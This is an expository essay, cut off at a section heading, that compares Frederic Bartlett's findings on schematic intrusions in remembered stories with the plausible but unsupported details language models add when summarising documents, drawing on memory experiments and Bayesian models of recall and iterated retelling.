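# Bartlett's schematic intrusions and the details language models invent when they recall or summarise documents

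## What Bartlett proposed and what a language model does with a document

A schematic intrusion is a detail that someone mistakenly remembers from a text and that brings the text closer to what they expected. The idea goes back to the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who described many such changes in *Remembering* (1932). Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also add plausible details when they summarise documents. The two errors look alike, but it is much less clear whether they have the same cause.

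Bartlett asked people in Cambridge to read a Native American story about warriors in canoes and later to write it out from memory. Wagoner (2015) reports in *Qualitative Experiments in Psychology* that by the second attempt, more than half of them had changed the canoes to boats. Suppose a school board's minutes state only that the board approved a new timetable and that the timetable starts in January, and a language model summarises them as "After a discussion, the board voted to approve a new timetable." The minutes contain no discussion or vote, although boards usually hold both.

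The change from "canoe" to "boat" is the more famous example, but it is weaker because every canoe is a boat, so the Cambridge readers had lost a detail more than they had added one. A better example is another common change, in which readers remembered the young men in the story as fishing when they had gone out to hunt seals.

### The story

In "The War of the Ghosts", as Bartlett (1932) printed it, two young men from Egulac go down to the river one night to hunt seals. It becomes foggy, they hear war-cries, and they hide behind a log. Five men come up in a canoe and invite them to join a raid on people up the river. One of the two refuses, since he might die and his relatives do not know where he is. The other goes. During the fight he hears a warrior say that they must hurry home because "that Indian" has been hit, and he thinks, "Oh, they are ghosts." The warriors tell him he is wounded,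 but he does not feel sick. He goes home, lights a fire and tells everybody what happened. At sunrise he falls down, something black comes out of his mouth, and he dies.

An English reader of the time would have seen no clear links between these events. Nothing in the text explains why the young man recognises the ghosts at that moment, why the wound does not hurt, or what the black thing is. Bartlett compared the effect to a silent film without its captions, and found that his readers supplied the missing links without noticing. He had chosen the story partly for this reason. In *Misremembering Bartlett*, Ost and Costall quote his explanation that folk tales come from a social environment very different from the readers' own and have features likely to change in transmission. Because he chose a text that was likely to change, his results may not carry over to school board minutes.

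The text had already changed. The anthropologist Franz Boas took the story down from one of the last speakers of Kathlamet, translated it with that speaker's help and smoothed the English. Bartlett then cut some phrases, including one about blood coming out of the man's anus. Wagoner regards this editing as an early stage of the process Bartlett wanted to study and called conventionalisation, in which a group adopts foreign material and reshapes it into familiar patterns.

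### Remembering as construction

Bartlett explained the changes with the concept of a schema, which he took from the neurologist Henry Head and altered considerably. He defined it as "an active organization of past reactions, or of past experiences". This definition is not very informative by itself, so Brewer and Nakamura (1984), in *The Nature and Functions of Schemas*, went through his book to work out what he meant. On their reading, a schema is an unconscious mental structure that holds general knowledge. For example, someone who has been in many offices knows what offices are like, and this knowledge is not just a collection of mental images of particular offices. The schema is "active" because people work to connect new material with what they already know, rather than simply putting it into a ready-made slot. Bartlett called this "effort after meaning".

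Bartlett's favourite comparison was with physical skill. A good tennis player can return a ball that arrives where no ball has arrived before, so the stroke can't be a replay of an old one. *Breaking from the Past* (Hirst, 2022) explains that the player produces it on the spot from accumulated skill and the circumstances of the moment. Bartlett thought that people produce memories of events in much the same way. A person starts with an overall impression of the story, such as that it is "not English", and perhaps one or two striking details, then builds an account around them that justifies the impression. Bartlett's *Autobiography* (1936) describes a rememberer as using a scheme made of materials from past life to construct whatever the effort to recall requires.

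The finished account can differ from the original through omission, rationalisation or intrusion. An omission is a detail that drops out, as the young man's excuse about having no arrows often did. Rationalisation was Bartlett's word for changes that make a strange story more coherent or more familiar to the teller. One reader first suspected something supernatural, then decided that "Ghosts" must be the name of a clan, and said this made the story easier to understand. An intrusion is a detail in the recall that the original does not contain. Rationalisation produced an intrusion when the black thing from the man's mouth was recalled as his soul.

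Some intrusions have nothing to do with schemas. If a reader put seven men in the canoe instead of five, the error need not reflect any general belief about canoes. Schematic intrusions move the account toward the typical. They interested Bartlett most because, as Hirst points out, they are hard to explain if memory is a storehouse, as people had long thought. Omissions fit that picture, since things in a store can go missing, but it is harder to see how a store could return something that nobody put there.

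### Did Bartlett believe in a fading trace?

In his best-known statement of the theory, Bartlett denied that remembering revives "fixed, lifeless and fragmentary traces". A trace, in this sense, is whatever the rememberer still holds of the particular text, as distinct from general knowledge. In the strictest version of the theory that Brewer and Nakamura find in the book, reading a story modifies the reader's schemas and leaves no separate record of the story that could fade. Many people would say Bartlett thought that the memory of a story fades and the schema fills the holes, but that is at best half of his view.

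Brewer and Nakamura think this strict version is wrong. It explains how a visitor to an office can later recall books that were not there, but not how the same visitor recalls that the typewriter was an Underwood, because general knowledge of offices does not include that fact. *Bartlett, Functionalism, and Modern Schema Theories*, a later commentary, likewise concludes that Bartlett offered no mechanism for keeping information in long-term memory.

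When he discussed his results, however, Bartlett came closer to accepting traces. One woman could recall two of the story's proper names some ten years after she first took part, and he conceded that such cases look very much like "the direct re-excitation of certain traces". Brewer and Nakamura conclude that he had an official theory without traces and an unofficial one in which some specific details survive and the schema supplies the rest. Almost all later schema theorists adopted the unofficial one. Ost and Costall agree about the tension but object to the labels, since the theory with traces takes up most of the book and the one without them appears mainly in Bartlett's summaries. They argue that Bartlett left out the qualifications when summarising his own work to tell a more coherent story, and that later textbooks copied the summaries.

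Even the version with traces doesn't settle which odd details will change. Bartlett saw some change into familiar ones and others survive untouched. Ost and Costall read the theory as predicting both outcomes, because people transform unfamiliar material if they can assimilate it to a schema and otherwise keep it more or less as it was. That is reasonable, but almost any result will fit unless one can tell beforehand which details people will assimilate. Brewer and Nakamura make a similar complaint.

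Bartlett also found people filling gaps almost immediately. In experiments on perception, he showed pictures for between a fifteenth and a quarter of a second and asked people what they had seen. One picture had a nearly illegible notice beside a gate, and 80% of his subjects read it as a warning about trespassing. One subject took a painting of two figures called Hubert and Arthur for a woman with a child, and changed this interpretation little over more than thirty further showings. The subjects had not forgotten anything in the ordinary sense, but had poor evidence and filled in the rest with what they expected. This matters for the comparison with language models because a model often has the document in its input.

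### How a language model reads and writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are common words or pieces of words, using a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. The weights hold the model's general knowledge, including that school boards tend to vote, and stay fixed in ordinary use.

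Hirst considers such networks a good model of Bartlett's schemas. A new experience changes weights across the network rather than leaving a separate record in one place. This seems roughly right as a description of training. But when a user gives a model the minutes of a meeting, the weights do not change. The minutes go into the context window, the text that the model can read directly while it writes its answer, and they stay there word for word.

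The model looks back at this text by means of attention. At each step it computes scores for the earlier tokens and draws more information from those with high scores. If it has just written "the timetable starts in", a high score for "January" in the minutes makes "January" a likely continuation. It then adds one token to its answer and repeats the procedure, with its own words now part of the text that it reads. One can write the probability of the next token as

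p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

where x is the document together with the user's request, the y's are the tokens of the answer, and θ stands for the weights. Both the document and the weights influence the result, but only one set of probabilities comes out, and nothing in it marks which of the two made a word likely. "January" may owe its probability to the minutes and "voted" to the weights, and the summary presents them in the same tone. If one takes the document out of x and leaves the request, the formula gives the model's prior, meaning what it would expect such minutes to contain without having seen them.

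How much of the document a model has to work with varies a great deal:

- The document is in the context window. The model is in the position of a person who writes a summary with the page open. No word of the text has faded, although the model may still use some parts of it badly.
- Only a summary or another compressed form remains. This happens in long conversations and long working sessions, when the software replaces earlier text with a summary so that the model can continue (compaction). If that summary leaves out January, the model can no longer look the date up. A person working from old notes has the same problem.
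- The model met the text only in training. Whatever it retains is in the weights, mixed with what it learned from everything else.

Bartlett's readers wrote from memory, so they are a poor comparison for a model that has the document in its context window, as it usually does when someone asks for a summary. The other two cases are closer, though neither is the same as a person recalling a story after fifteen minutes or ten years.

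### Names for the errors

An unsupported detail is a statement in a summary that the source neither states nor implies, whether or not it is true. If the minutes of a school board meeting don't indicate that the board voted, a summary that mentions a vote contains an unsupported detail, even if someone who was there could confirm the vote. Replacing "hunting seals" with "fishing" also introduces an unsupported detail, but replacing "canoe" with "boat" does not, because a canoe is a boat.

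An invented detail can add to a document or contradict it. "The board voted" adds something the minutes don't mention, while "The timetable starts in September" contradicts them. Both could come from the same expectation, since school years often begin in September, but the contradiction is more surprising when the document is in the context window, because the model had the right answer available.

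Such errors are usually called "hallucinations". Writers use the word both for statements that are false about the world and for statements that a given source does not support, and a statement can be one without the other, as the unrecorded vote shows. Some writers prefer "confabulation", because a hallucination in the medical sense is a perception of something that is not there, and a model that invents a vote has not misperceived anything. In the study of memory disorders, confabulations are false accounts that patients give without intending to deceive, apparently believing that they remember. The term better describes a fluent account with an invented part, presented as if the model had read it. But unlike "unsupported detail", which implies no cause, "confabulation" also suggests a gap in memory, and it is disputed whether a model has any such gap when it has the full text.

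### The question

Bartlett's account, as most later theorists adopted it, makes two claims about added details, and either could be true of language models without the other.

One claim is that the model's prior determines which way its errors go. If so, errors about the starting date should move it toward September far more often than toward March, and they should match what the same model writes when it has no minutes to read. The other claim is that a weak trace of the document causes the errors. If so, a model with an unchanged prior should add more of these details as less of the document remains available, and few or none with the full text in its context window. A model might well fit the first claim but not the second. For example, it might write "voted" even with the full minutes in its window, because summaries of meetings usually contain that word. Expectation would then have shaped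 the error without any forgetting.

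## Experiments on how people recall unfamiliar stories

Bartlett's experiments are relevant to both claims, but he did not design them to distinguish between the two. They provide many examples of added details but reveal little about how often or why people add them. Psychologists later ran more controlled versions, and for a long time several of them doubted that his results would hold up.

### Bartlett's methods

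In Bartlett's method of repeated reproduction, the same person recalls the same material several times. Twenty people, including students, colleagues and other Cambridge residents, read "The War of the Ghosts" twice at their normal speed and wrote down what they remembered about 15 minutes later. Bartlett then asked them for further versions at irregular and increasingly long intervals, in one case after ten years. According to Wagoner, Bartlett wanted to catch the changes as they happened, because people would settle on a fixed version if the gaps were too short, and he would miss the intermediate stages if they were too long.

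The biggest changes came in the first version, which readers wrote after only a quarter of an hour. That version set the order and shape of the story, and later versions mostly lost detail. The place names Egulac and Kalama turned into other names before they disappeared. Some intrusions developed in two steps. A reader first wrote down the strange detail more or less correctly but mentioned an explanation of it to Bartlett. In later versions, the explanation replaced the detail. So at least some schematic intrusions start as interpretations of something the person still remembers.

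A less famous experiment better shows where added details come from. Bartlett showed 20 people the faces of five military men for ten seconds each, and half an hour later asked questions about them. Some questions about a face mentioned details it did not have. People sometimes gave a man a pipe or moustache that belonged to another man in the series, but they added details from outside the series about twice as often. Some added familiar cap badges that none of the five had worn; the First World War had made such badges a matter of general interest. General knowledge therefore caused more errors than confusion between the faces did, although Bartlett's questions had suggested some of the false details.

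For serial reproduction, a method suggested by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, Bartlett gave one person's version of a story to the next person to read and recall, as in the telephone game. In one chain, the "something black" that comes out of a dying man's mouth became a black thing that rushed out, and then a great black thing that flew out. A later reader wrote that "his soul fled black from his mouth". In a version after that, his spirit left the world, and in the last version he simply died. No single reader made a very large change, but together they replaced a puzzling event with an ordinary one.

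The chains of retelling also distorted familiar material. Bartlett passed a newspaper report of a cricket match along a chain of readers. Nearly all of them were keen on sport and knew the technical terms, yet they made almost every possible error. He admitted that one would have expected them to be very accurate. The result is awkward for schema theory because these readers had the schemas that should have helped them.

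Bartlett wrote that his book would contain "no statistics whatever", and it contains almost none. He printed complete versions by selected readers and occasionally gave a proportion. The memory researcher Henry Roediger later complained that Bartlett never varied one condition while holding the others constant. Wagoner defends Bartlett by arguing that averages hide the process, and indeed no average would have revealed an explanation gradually replacing a detail. But selected examples can't show how common such changes are, or separate the effect of time from the effect of retelling, since people who recalled the story after a longer delay had usually also told it more often.

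Bartlett also chose not to stress accuracy, because people seldom aim for it in ordinary life. As a result, some participants may have known that they were making things up.

### Memory or invention?

Several psychologists tested parts of Bartlett's account in the 1950s and early 1960s. Wagoner describes a 1955 experiment in which Kay read the original story aloud again after each of his participants' attempts to recall it, over six sessions. Each participant's later versions remained very similar to their first, including its mistakes, even though they had heard the correct text again each time. Forgetting is therefore unlikely to fully explain these mistakes.

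Paul (1959) asked whether people changed "The War of the Ghosts", a Kathlamet story, because it has gaps or because it was unfamiliar to them. He wrote a version that filled the gaps, and people recalled it more accurately than the original. They recalled a story about secretaries better still. Both factors may matter, though the secretaries story differs from the Kathlamet one in more than familiarity. Paul also noticed that some people habitually added material to hold a story together, while others stripped it down. When he had stories passed along chains of people who were all of one type, the stories changed in the direction he predicted.

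Johnson (1962) found that details people left unaltered in their first recall lasted better into the second than details they had made more conventional. This seemed to go against Bartlett, because if schemas preserve what fits them, the more conventional details should have lasted better. Wagoner replies that some of the unaltered details may have come through the first recall unchanged because they already fitted a schema.

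Gauld and Stephenson (1967) raised the most serious doubt, which was whether Bartlett's readers had been trying to remember or were "deliberately inventing material to fill in gaps in their memories". They told people to write down only what they were certain of, and found few errors. Less conscientious people made more errors. Gauld and Stephenson concluded that the errors came mainly from pressure to produce a complete and coherent story, and that their results to some extent undermined Bartlett's theory.

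Gauld and Stephenson's experiments were too weak a test of reconstruction to support this conclusion. As Wagoner points out, people recalled the story immediately after hearing it, so they had little time to forget. The scoring also counted only extreme departures from the text as errors, and left out omissions, mistaken place names, changes in the order of events and substitutions such as "boats" for "canoes". Still, Gauld and Stephenson had found a real problem with written recall, which depends both on what someone remembers and on how sure they feel they must be before writing it down. Loose instructions lower that standard, and an experimenter who sees only the page can't tell a false memory from a guess.

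Bartlett answered them in a paper he never published. He wrote that he had meant only that literal recall "requires special constricting conditions", not that it was impossible. Strict instructions are presumably such a condition, but they may only stop people from reporting false memories rather than prevent the memories from forming. No one tested the instructions over a longer delay for another three decades.

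### What happens with time

Bartlett's readers remembered less each time, but in other experiments people who took repeated tests remembered more. Wheeler and Roediger (1992), in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing*, traced the difference mainly to the interval between tests. People recalled more on each attempt when the intervals were short, even of "The War of the Ghosts", and forgot when the intervals were long. Taking several tests soon after reading also greatly improved recall a week later. Retelling a story therefore does not in itself cause forgetting. Bartlett had combined many retellings, which help memory, with long gaps, which harm it.

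Bergman and Roediger (1999), in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?*, followed Bartlett's procedure closely but used fixed delays. People recalled the story after 15 minutes and again after a week, and the researchers retested everyone they could still reach after six months. They wrote that nobody had successfully replicated Bartlett's experiments before. Wagoner disagrees, pointing out that there had been replications since the 1930s, which memory researchers had apparently forgotten.

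Their scoring separated major distortions from minor ones, which change the wording but keep the meaning. Accurate recall fell with time, and major distortions made up a growing share of what people recalled. A chart in Van Selst's lecture slides, *Memory Distortions* (2013), shows both proportions on a scale that ends at 25%, so even after 15 minutes people recalled no more than a quarter of the story accurately by this standard.

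The distorted share of what people recall can grow even if they make fewer distortions. Suppose someone recalls ten parts of the story correctly and five with major distortions, then a week later recalls four correctly and four with major distortions. The distorted share has risen from a third to a half. But Bergman and Roediger also found that people added entirely new statements at long delays, which is more than a change in proportions.

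In one experiment, some participants received loose instructions and others strict ones. The instructions seemed to make a difference at the first recall but made none a week later. This is the best reply so far to Gauld and Stephenson, because if people had known that their distortions were guesses, strict instructions should have kept suppressing them. Possibly people lose track of which parts they read and which they supplied, though the result does not prove it.

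When Wynn and Logie (1998) repeatedly asked new undergraduates to recall their first days at university, however, the students forgot little and made very few errors. They had lived through the events and understood them, while Bartlett's readers had spent a few minutes with a story that puzzled them. His results therefore apply best to material that people meet briefly and only half understand.

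*Bartlett revisited* (2014) compared Bartlett's two methods using word lists instead of a story. The words on each list, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", all relate to a word that is absent from it, here "sleep". Psychologists call the absent word a critical lure because people often recall it as if they had seen it. People who recalled the same list repeatedly kept about as many of the real words each time, but the real words steadily dropped out when people passed a list along a chain. Recall of the lures held steady under both methods, so the chains' lists became less accurate as lures made up a growing share of them.

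### Does a weaker memory contain more additions?

Denis, DiPietro and colleagues (2024), in *Sleep and retrieval practice both strengthen and distort story recollection*, found a more complicated pattern than the simplest version of Bartlett's account, in which people add more as they remember less. They had 114 Harvard students listen twice to "The War of the Ghosts", at either nine in the morning or nine in the evening. After 15 minutes of arithmetic, half of the students wrote the story down and the other half left. Everyone came back 12 hours later to recall it, by which time the evening groups had slept.

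The researchers divided the story into 42 statements and sorted people's changes into categories, which included:

- **Modification:** different wording with essentially the same meaning.
- **Inference:** an event that the story does not state but that a reader could reasonably assume, such as one of the young men getting into the canoe.
- **Normalisation:** a change toward what Harvard students would find normal, such as a fishing trip in place of a seal hunt.
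- **Importation:** an entirely new element, such as warriors who fight with guns.

The students who stayed awake and did not recall the story early did worst. Compared with them, students who slept accurately recalled 1.58 more statements on average, and students who stayed awake but had written the story down early recalled 1.32 more. Both groups also added more inferences, by 1.39 and 1.33 respectively.

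This makes sense because an inference depends on remembering parts of the story. To infer that the young man got into the canoe, a reader has to remember that there was a canoe and that he went with the warriors. Adding guns requires much less memory of the text, and importations of this kind followed a different pattern. Among the students who stayed awake, those who had not recalled the story early imported more new elements than those who had. It therefore matters a good deal whether inferences like the one about the canoe, which hardly go beyond the story, are counted as additions along with full intrusions like the guns.

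Denis and colleagues acknowledge that some categories had very low scores. The averages for accurate statements were only two or three out of 42 because "accurate" meant nearly word for word. The researchers also asked students to write as many facts as possible and to use the full ten minutes. Students who had slept wrote more statements in total, so they may have been more willing to write things down, which is similar to the doubt Gauld and Stephenson had raised.

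### Familiar stories

If schemas change unfamiliar stories, people should recall familiar ones better. In a 2022 experiment, 80 psychology students passed two stories along 16 chains of five people. The stories were "The War of the Ghosts" and the American urban legend of the vanishing hitchhiker, in which a doctor gives a young woman a lift, finds the back seat empty when he reaches her house, and learns that she died in an accident almost two years earlier. Half of the chains had to recall the stories as if for a police officer, without guessing, and the other half as if for a friend.

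People recalled the legend slightly better than Bartlett's story. Averaged over the five positions in the chain, their versions contained 24% of the legend's details and 21% of those in Bartlett's story. There was no reliable difference in recall of the broad themes. The audience made a somewhat larger difference, with versions for the strict audience containing 25% of the details and those for the friend 20%. The strict audience helped mainly with the legend, and its advantage in details had gone by the fourth retelling. Both stories deteriorated at about the same rate, although one might have expected the stranger one to change faster.

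The scoring measured only what people retained of the story, not what they added. An intrusion could even count as correct. A version in which the men went fishing, one of the best-known changes in Bartlett's book, received full credit for the theme of a fishing or hunting trip.

A familiar story is usually also easier to follow, and most experiments vary the two together. Alaoui-Soce and Tamir (2026), in *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory*, tried to separate them. Their participants recalled a story on five days in a row. A computer program scored the similarity of any two versions as

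similarity = content × order

The content score is the share of sentences in each version that have a close match in the other. The order score is a correlation that measures how closely the matching sentences follow the same sequence. The scores agreed fairly well with people's judgements of similarity (a correlation of 0.67).

To test coherence, they wrote a new story on the plot of "Cinderella", about a girl called Sara who tries to win a science fair, and gave some people its sentences in random order. Those who read the coherent version changed it less from day to day on all five days and stayed closer to what they had read. To test familiarity, they compared this story with an equally coherent one in which Sara organises the fair and helps somebody else win recognition. People changed the unfamiliar story more than the familiar one only in the first retelling. After that, people repeated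 the two stories equally consistently, though on most days their versions of the unfamiliar story remained further from the original. Kay had similarly found in 1955 that people soon settle on a version and keep to it, whether or not it is a good one.

From the first day, people who read the scrambled sentences recalled versions closer to the orderly story, which they had never seen, than to the jumble they had read. They had evidently put the events back into a sensible sequence. They could have sorted out much of the plot without thinking of Cinderella, just by knowing that people enter a competition before winning it.

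Alaoui-Soce and Tamir used only one familiar plot, and many people dropped out before the fifth day, which left 56 participants in the experiment on coherence and 55 in the one on familiarity. Participants also had to write at least 350 words each day about a story of about 750 words. Anyone who remembered too little to reach 350 had to pad, so these versions too may contain a fair amount of deliberate filler.

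All such comparisons are also hard to interpret because people may recall a familiar story better either by retaining more of it or by guessing right more often. In an experiment from 1981 that Van Selst describes, Brewer and Treyens left 30 students in an office for 35 seconds and then asked them what had been in it. Nine remembered books, although there were none. If the researchers had put books on the shelves, the same nine answers would have looked like good memory. A test can reveal a schematic guess only where the material differs from what people expect, as it often does in a strange story.

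### Did Bartlett think that memory is unreliable?

Textbooks commonly credit Bartlett with discovering that remembering always distorts the past to some degree. Writers on both memory and psychotherapy have cited him in disputes over whether adults can recover lost memories of childhood abuse. Ost and Costall object that he never consistently held that remembering always distorts, and that his experiments could not have established it.

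Bartlett wrote in one of his summaries that remembering is "hardly ever really exact". But his book also describes a Swazi herdsman who could recall old cattle transactions in precise detail, and an old man who told his adventures in almost the same words every time. And when people passed drawings along Bartlett's chains, they tended to keep trivial details that did not seem to represent anything. He did not treat such cases as exceptions. He thought the herdsman's interest in cattle gave him a detailed schema into which new transactions fitted, and that a person with a settled schema may have no reason to rebuild it.

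Ost and Costall suspect that Bartlett overstated his case because he had a reputation to establish when the book came out. They seem right that his evidence shows people reconstruct more than psychologists of his time commonly admitted, but not that people always get things wrong.

Reconstruction can also correct an error. In *Sociocultural mediators of remembering*, Wagoner and Gillespie had 20 people recall "The War of the Ghosts" in pairs, so that they did some of their reconstructing aloud. One man said that two men were hunting. His partner objected that they were looking for seals, and together they arrived at "hunting seals", which matches the story and which neither had said at first. *Defending the narrative self* discusses a related argument from later memory researchers that many alterations are useful because people need the past in a form that serves the present. Reconstruction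 may benefit people in this way, but a useful alteration can still be false.

### The direction of the changes

Psychologists have fairly good evidence that people forget an unfamiliar story over weeks and months and distort a growing share of what they still remember. It is harder to measure whether these changes bring the story closer to what people already expect, because researchers first have to establish what those expectations are.

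One way to test whether schemas shape recall is to compare people with different expectations. Bartlett compared a chain of Indian readers with a chain of English readers and found that the Indian readers elaborated the story more. Wagoner also describes a 1937 study in which Nadel wrote a story for children from two Nigerian tribes, and the children remembered it in line with the patterns of their own groups. Ten years later, Taylor compared Indian and English students on "The War of the Ghosts". With only one story, however, a difference between two groups might reflect education or language as much as their schemas. A stronger test would give both groups a story from each culture. If each group changed the foreign story more, and changed it toward its own customs, the difficulty of one story or the poorer memory of one group could not explain the result.

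Expectations also change over time. Several of Wagoner and Gillespie's participants recalled that the young man was himself a ghost. The story does not indicate this, and none of Bartlett's readers had written it. Wagoner and Gillespie suggest that the participants had in mind films such as *The Sixth Sense*, in which the hero discovers at the end that he has been dead all along. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why Bartlett's Cambridge readers, who took part before the 1920s, did not make the same mistake.

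Stereotypes are easier to identify in advance. In the 1940s, Allport and Postman had people pass a description of a picture along chains. The picture showed a white man holding a razor on an underground train, but in more than half of the experiments the retellings ended up putting the razor in a Black man's hand. Bangerter (2000) passed a scientific account of conception along chains, and people came to describe the sperm as active and the egg as passive. But Kashima (2000) found that people early in a chain tended to reproduce story details that contradicted gender stereotypes, and that stereotypical details survived better only toward the end.

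Denis and colleagues, unusually, counted changes toward the familiar (normalisations) separately. If a weak memory of the text causes normalisations, the students who remembered least should have made the most. But normalisations did not differ reliably between the four groups, even though accuracy did. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, though, because there were so few errors to count and the delay was only 12 hours.

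## How a weak trace and prior expectations combine in recall

It is easy to say that expectations fill in for a weak memory, but the phrase leaves open how far a memory should shift and when it should stay as it was. Psychologists have made the idea more exact by treating recall as a kind of inference. A rememberer has a noisy trace of the text and a prior, and has to judge from both what the text probably contained. Xu and Griffiths (2010), in *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction*, analysed Bartlett's chains of retelling in this way. They began with Bayes' rule, which for a remembered text amounts to

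P(version | trace) ∝ P(trace | version) × P(version)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, and the middle term is the probability that a given version of the text would leave the trace the rememberer now has. The rule describes what an ideal reasoner would conclude, and people might come close to it without calculating anything.

### A number and a word

Suppose a newspaper gives the length of a school board meeting as 60 minutes. A reader who knows such meetings expects about 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 10, so that roughly two thirds of meetings last between 20 and 40. If the reader's expectations and the noise in the trace both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, Bayes' rule reduces to a weighted average:

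estimate = w × trace + (1 − w) × prior mean

w = prior variance / (prior variance + trace noise variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. The estimate then depends on the noise as follows:

| Standard deviation of the trace noise | w | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 1 | 60 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 45 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 0.2 | 36 minutes |

These figures are averages over many readers, because the noise might leave one reader with a trace of 52 minutes and another with 67. With moderate noise, the typical reader recalls 45 minutes, which is neither what the newspaper printed nor what the reader would have guessed.

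Words cannot blend like this, because nothing lies halfway between a canoe and a boat. Instead, the prior changes the odds. Suppose that someone gives "canoe" a probability of 0.05 before reading and "boat" 0.95, and that what they retain of the text is ten times as likely to come from "canoe" as from "boat". Then

P(canoe) = (0.05 × 10) / (0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.34

The trace clearly favours "canoe", the right word, but "boat" is still more probable. If the evidence favoured "canoe" by 100 to 1, the probability of "canoe" would rise to 0.84. The same calculation with "hunting seals" in place of "canoe" and "fishing" in place of "boat" would produce a real intrusion.

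At odds of 10 to 1, a reader who always writes the most probable word will write "boat" every time. A reader who samples, choosing each word in proportion to its probability, will still write "canoe" about a third of the time. The difference matters for long chains of retelling and for language models, which can choose words either way.

### Why a biased memory can be more accurate

If the prior is right about the world, the weighted average is more accurate than the trace alone, even though it is biased. If meeting lengths vary as the reader expects and the trace noise is 20 minutes, a reader who trusted only the trace would typically be 20 minutes out, and one who always answered "30" would be 10 minutes out. Combining the trace with the prior reduces the typical error to about 9 minutes. With trace noise of 10 minutes, the combination is about 7 minutes out, compared with 10 for either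 source alone. Xu and Griffiths credit Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea (2000) with suggesting that biases in memory may come from a process that improves memory.

The gain comes with larger errors in unusual cases. A 60-minute meeting lies three standard deviations above what the reader expects, and with noise of 10 minutes the estimate is on average 15 minutes too low, whereas the trace alone would be right on average. "The War of the Ghosts" was unusual in a similar way for the Cambridge readers. Their prior also came from English stories and was a poor guide to Kathlamet ones, so relying on it distorted their recall and did little to make it more accurate.

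One possible reason the trace is noisy is that storage is limited, so memory has to compress what it keeps. Nagy, Török and Orbán (2020), in *Optimal forgetting*, argue that ordinary compression methods produce the wrong kind of errors to explain human memory. A heavily compressed photograph turns blocky, while a person who half remembers a scene describes a clear one with some wrong things in it. Using chess games, ordinary text and hand-drawn sketches, Nagy and colleagues get closer to the human pattern with compression that relies on a generative model, which has learned what its environment is usually like and can produce typical examples of it. *A compressed code for memory discrimination* also links heavier compression of images to false alarms, in which people mistake a similar image for one they studied.

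Some errors are unavoidable once the trace is small enough. Colaco and Lahjouji (2026), in *What to Keep, What to Forget*, derive a lower bound for any system that has to answer from a compressed memory, whether the memory is a summary, a vector or a store of notes:

P(error) ≥ (H − B − 1) / log₂ N

H is the uncertainty about the answer without the memory, in bits, B is the memory's capacity in bits, and N is the number of possible answers. The bound applies when the memory holds fewer bits than the answer requires. If a document contains one of 1,024 equally likely names, H is 10 bits, and a 4-bit memory gives the wrong name at least half of the time, whatever its design.

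The bound doesn't determine which errors occur. A system with too small a trace could in principle fail at random, but the prior makes some wrong answers more likely than others. The prior also reduces the size of the trace needed to store typical documents, because H is small when a reader could have guessed most of the content. A strange story needs a larger trace to be recalled as accurately.

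### Why chains of retelling drift toward the prior

In a chain, each reader's estimate becomes the next reader's text. If w is 0.5 throughout and the prior mean is 30 minutes, the expected length of the meeting runs

60, 45, 37.5, 33.75, …

so each retelling halves the distance to 30. With w at 0.2 the chain is within a minute and a half of 30 after two retellings. Every reader makes the best estimate from the version they received, but that version already contains the previous readers' expectations, and applying the same prior again counts it twice, then three times, and so on.

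In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) proved a much more general result about how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. If all learners share a prior and choose a language by sampling from the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives them, then in the long run the chance that a learner speaks a particular language equals its prior probability. This long-run probability doesn't depend on the first learner's language or on how much data passes from one learner to the next.

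Their simplest example has two languages, and one can replace these with "canoe" and "boat". Suppose each reader's trace points to the word they actually read in 10 cases out of 11, and the priors are 0.05 and 0.95 as before. A reader who sees "canoe" then changes it to "boat" with probability 0.686, and a reader who sees "boat" changes it to "canoe" with probability 0.036. In the long run, the share of versions with "canoe" is

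0.036 / (0.036 + 0.686) ≈ 0.05

which is the prior. If the trace is right in 100 cases out of 101, both changes become rarer, but the long-run share is still 0.05. After three readers, the chance of finding a canoe in the story is 7% in the first chain and 58% in the second, so a better memory delays the outcome without altering it. Only a perfect trace prevents it. If neither word ever changes into the other, the chain keeps whichever it began with.

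Readers who always choose the most probable word behave differently. With the weaker trace they all write "boat", even though its prior is only 95%. With the stronger trace they write whichever word it favours. The rare errors are then equally common in both directions, so in the long run "canoe" and "boat" appear equally often, as they would if readers had no prior. Griffiths and Kalish found that, in general, the outcome for such learners depends on the quality of the information as well as on the prior, so even in theory a chain does not always end at the prior.

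Xu and Griffiths tested the prediction on people with drawings of fish that differed only in width. They first taught two groups to tell fish-farm fish from ocean fish. The fish-farm fish averaged 3.66 cm wide for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each person then saw a fish for half a second and adjusted another one to match it from memory. The next person in the chain saw the adjusted fish. After 18 people, chains that had begun with the same widths averaged 3.20 cm in the first group and 3.68 cm in the second.

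The two groups drifted apart, as their training predicts, but by less than half of the trained difference, and both ended below the averages they had learned. The result was similar when individuals unknowingly reproduced their own earlier answers, with averages of 3.32 and 4.01 cm. Xu and Griffiths suspected that people already had their own ideas about how wide a fish is. Chains without any training showed a general bias that helps to explain the shortfall. So researchers may not know a person's whole prior even after training them on one in the laboratory, and they know far less about the prior someone brings to a folk tale.

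*Evaluating Models of Robust Word Recognition with Serial Reproduction* (2021) extends the method to spoken sentences, which retelling should gradually turn into what people expect others to say. The learners need not follow Bayes' rule exactly. As *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) recounts, Ferdinand and colleagues (2019) found that imperfect learning followed by imperfect reproduction was enough to produce similar dynamics in learners that adjust step by step to reduce their errors, as neural networks do. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) uses the convergence result in reverse, running chains on a language model to find its prior.

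### A language model that recalls from a compressed trace

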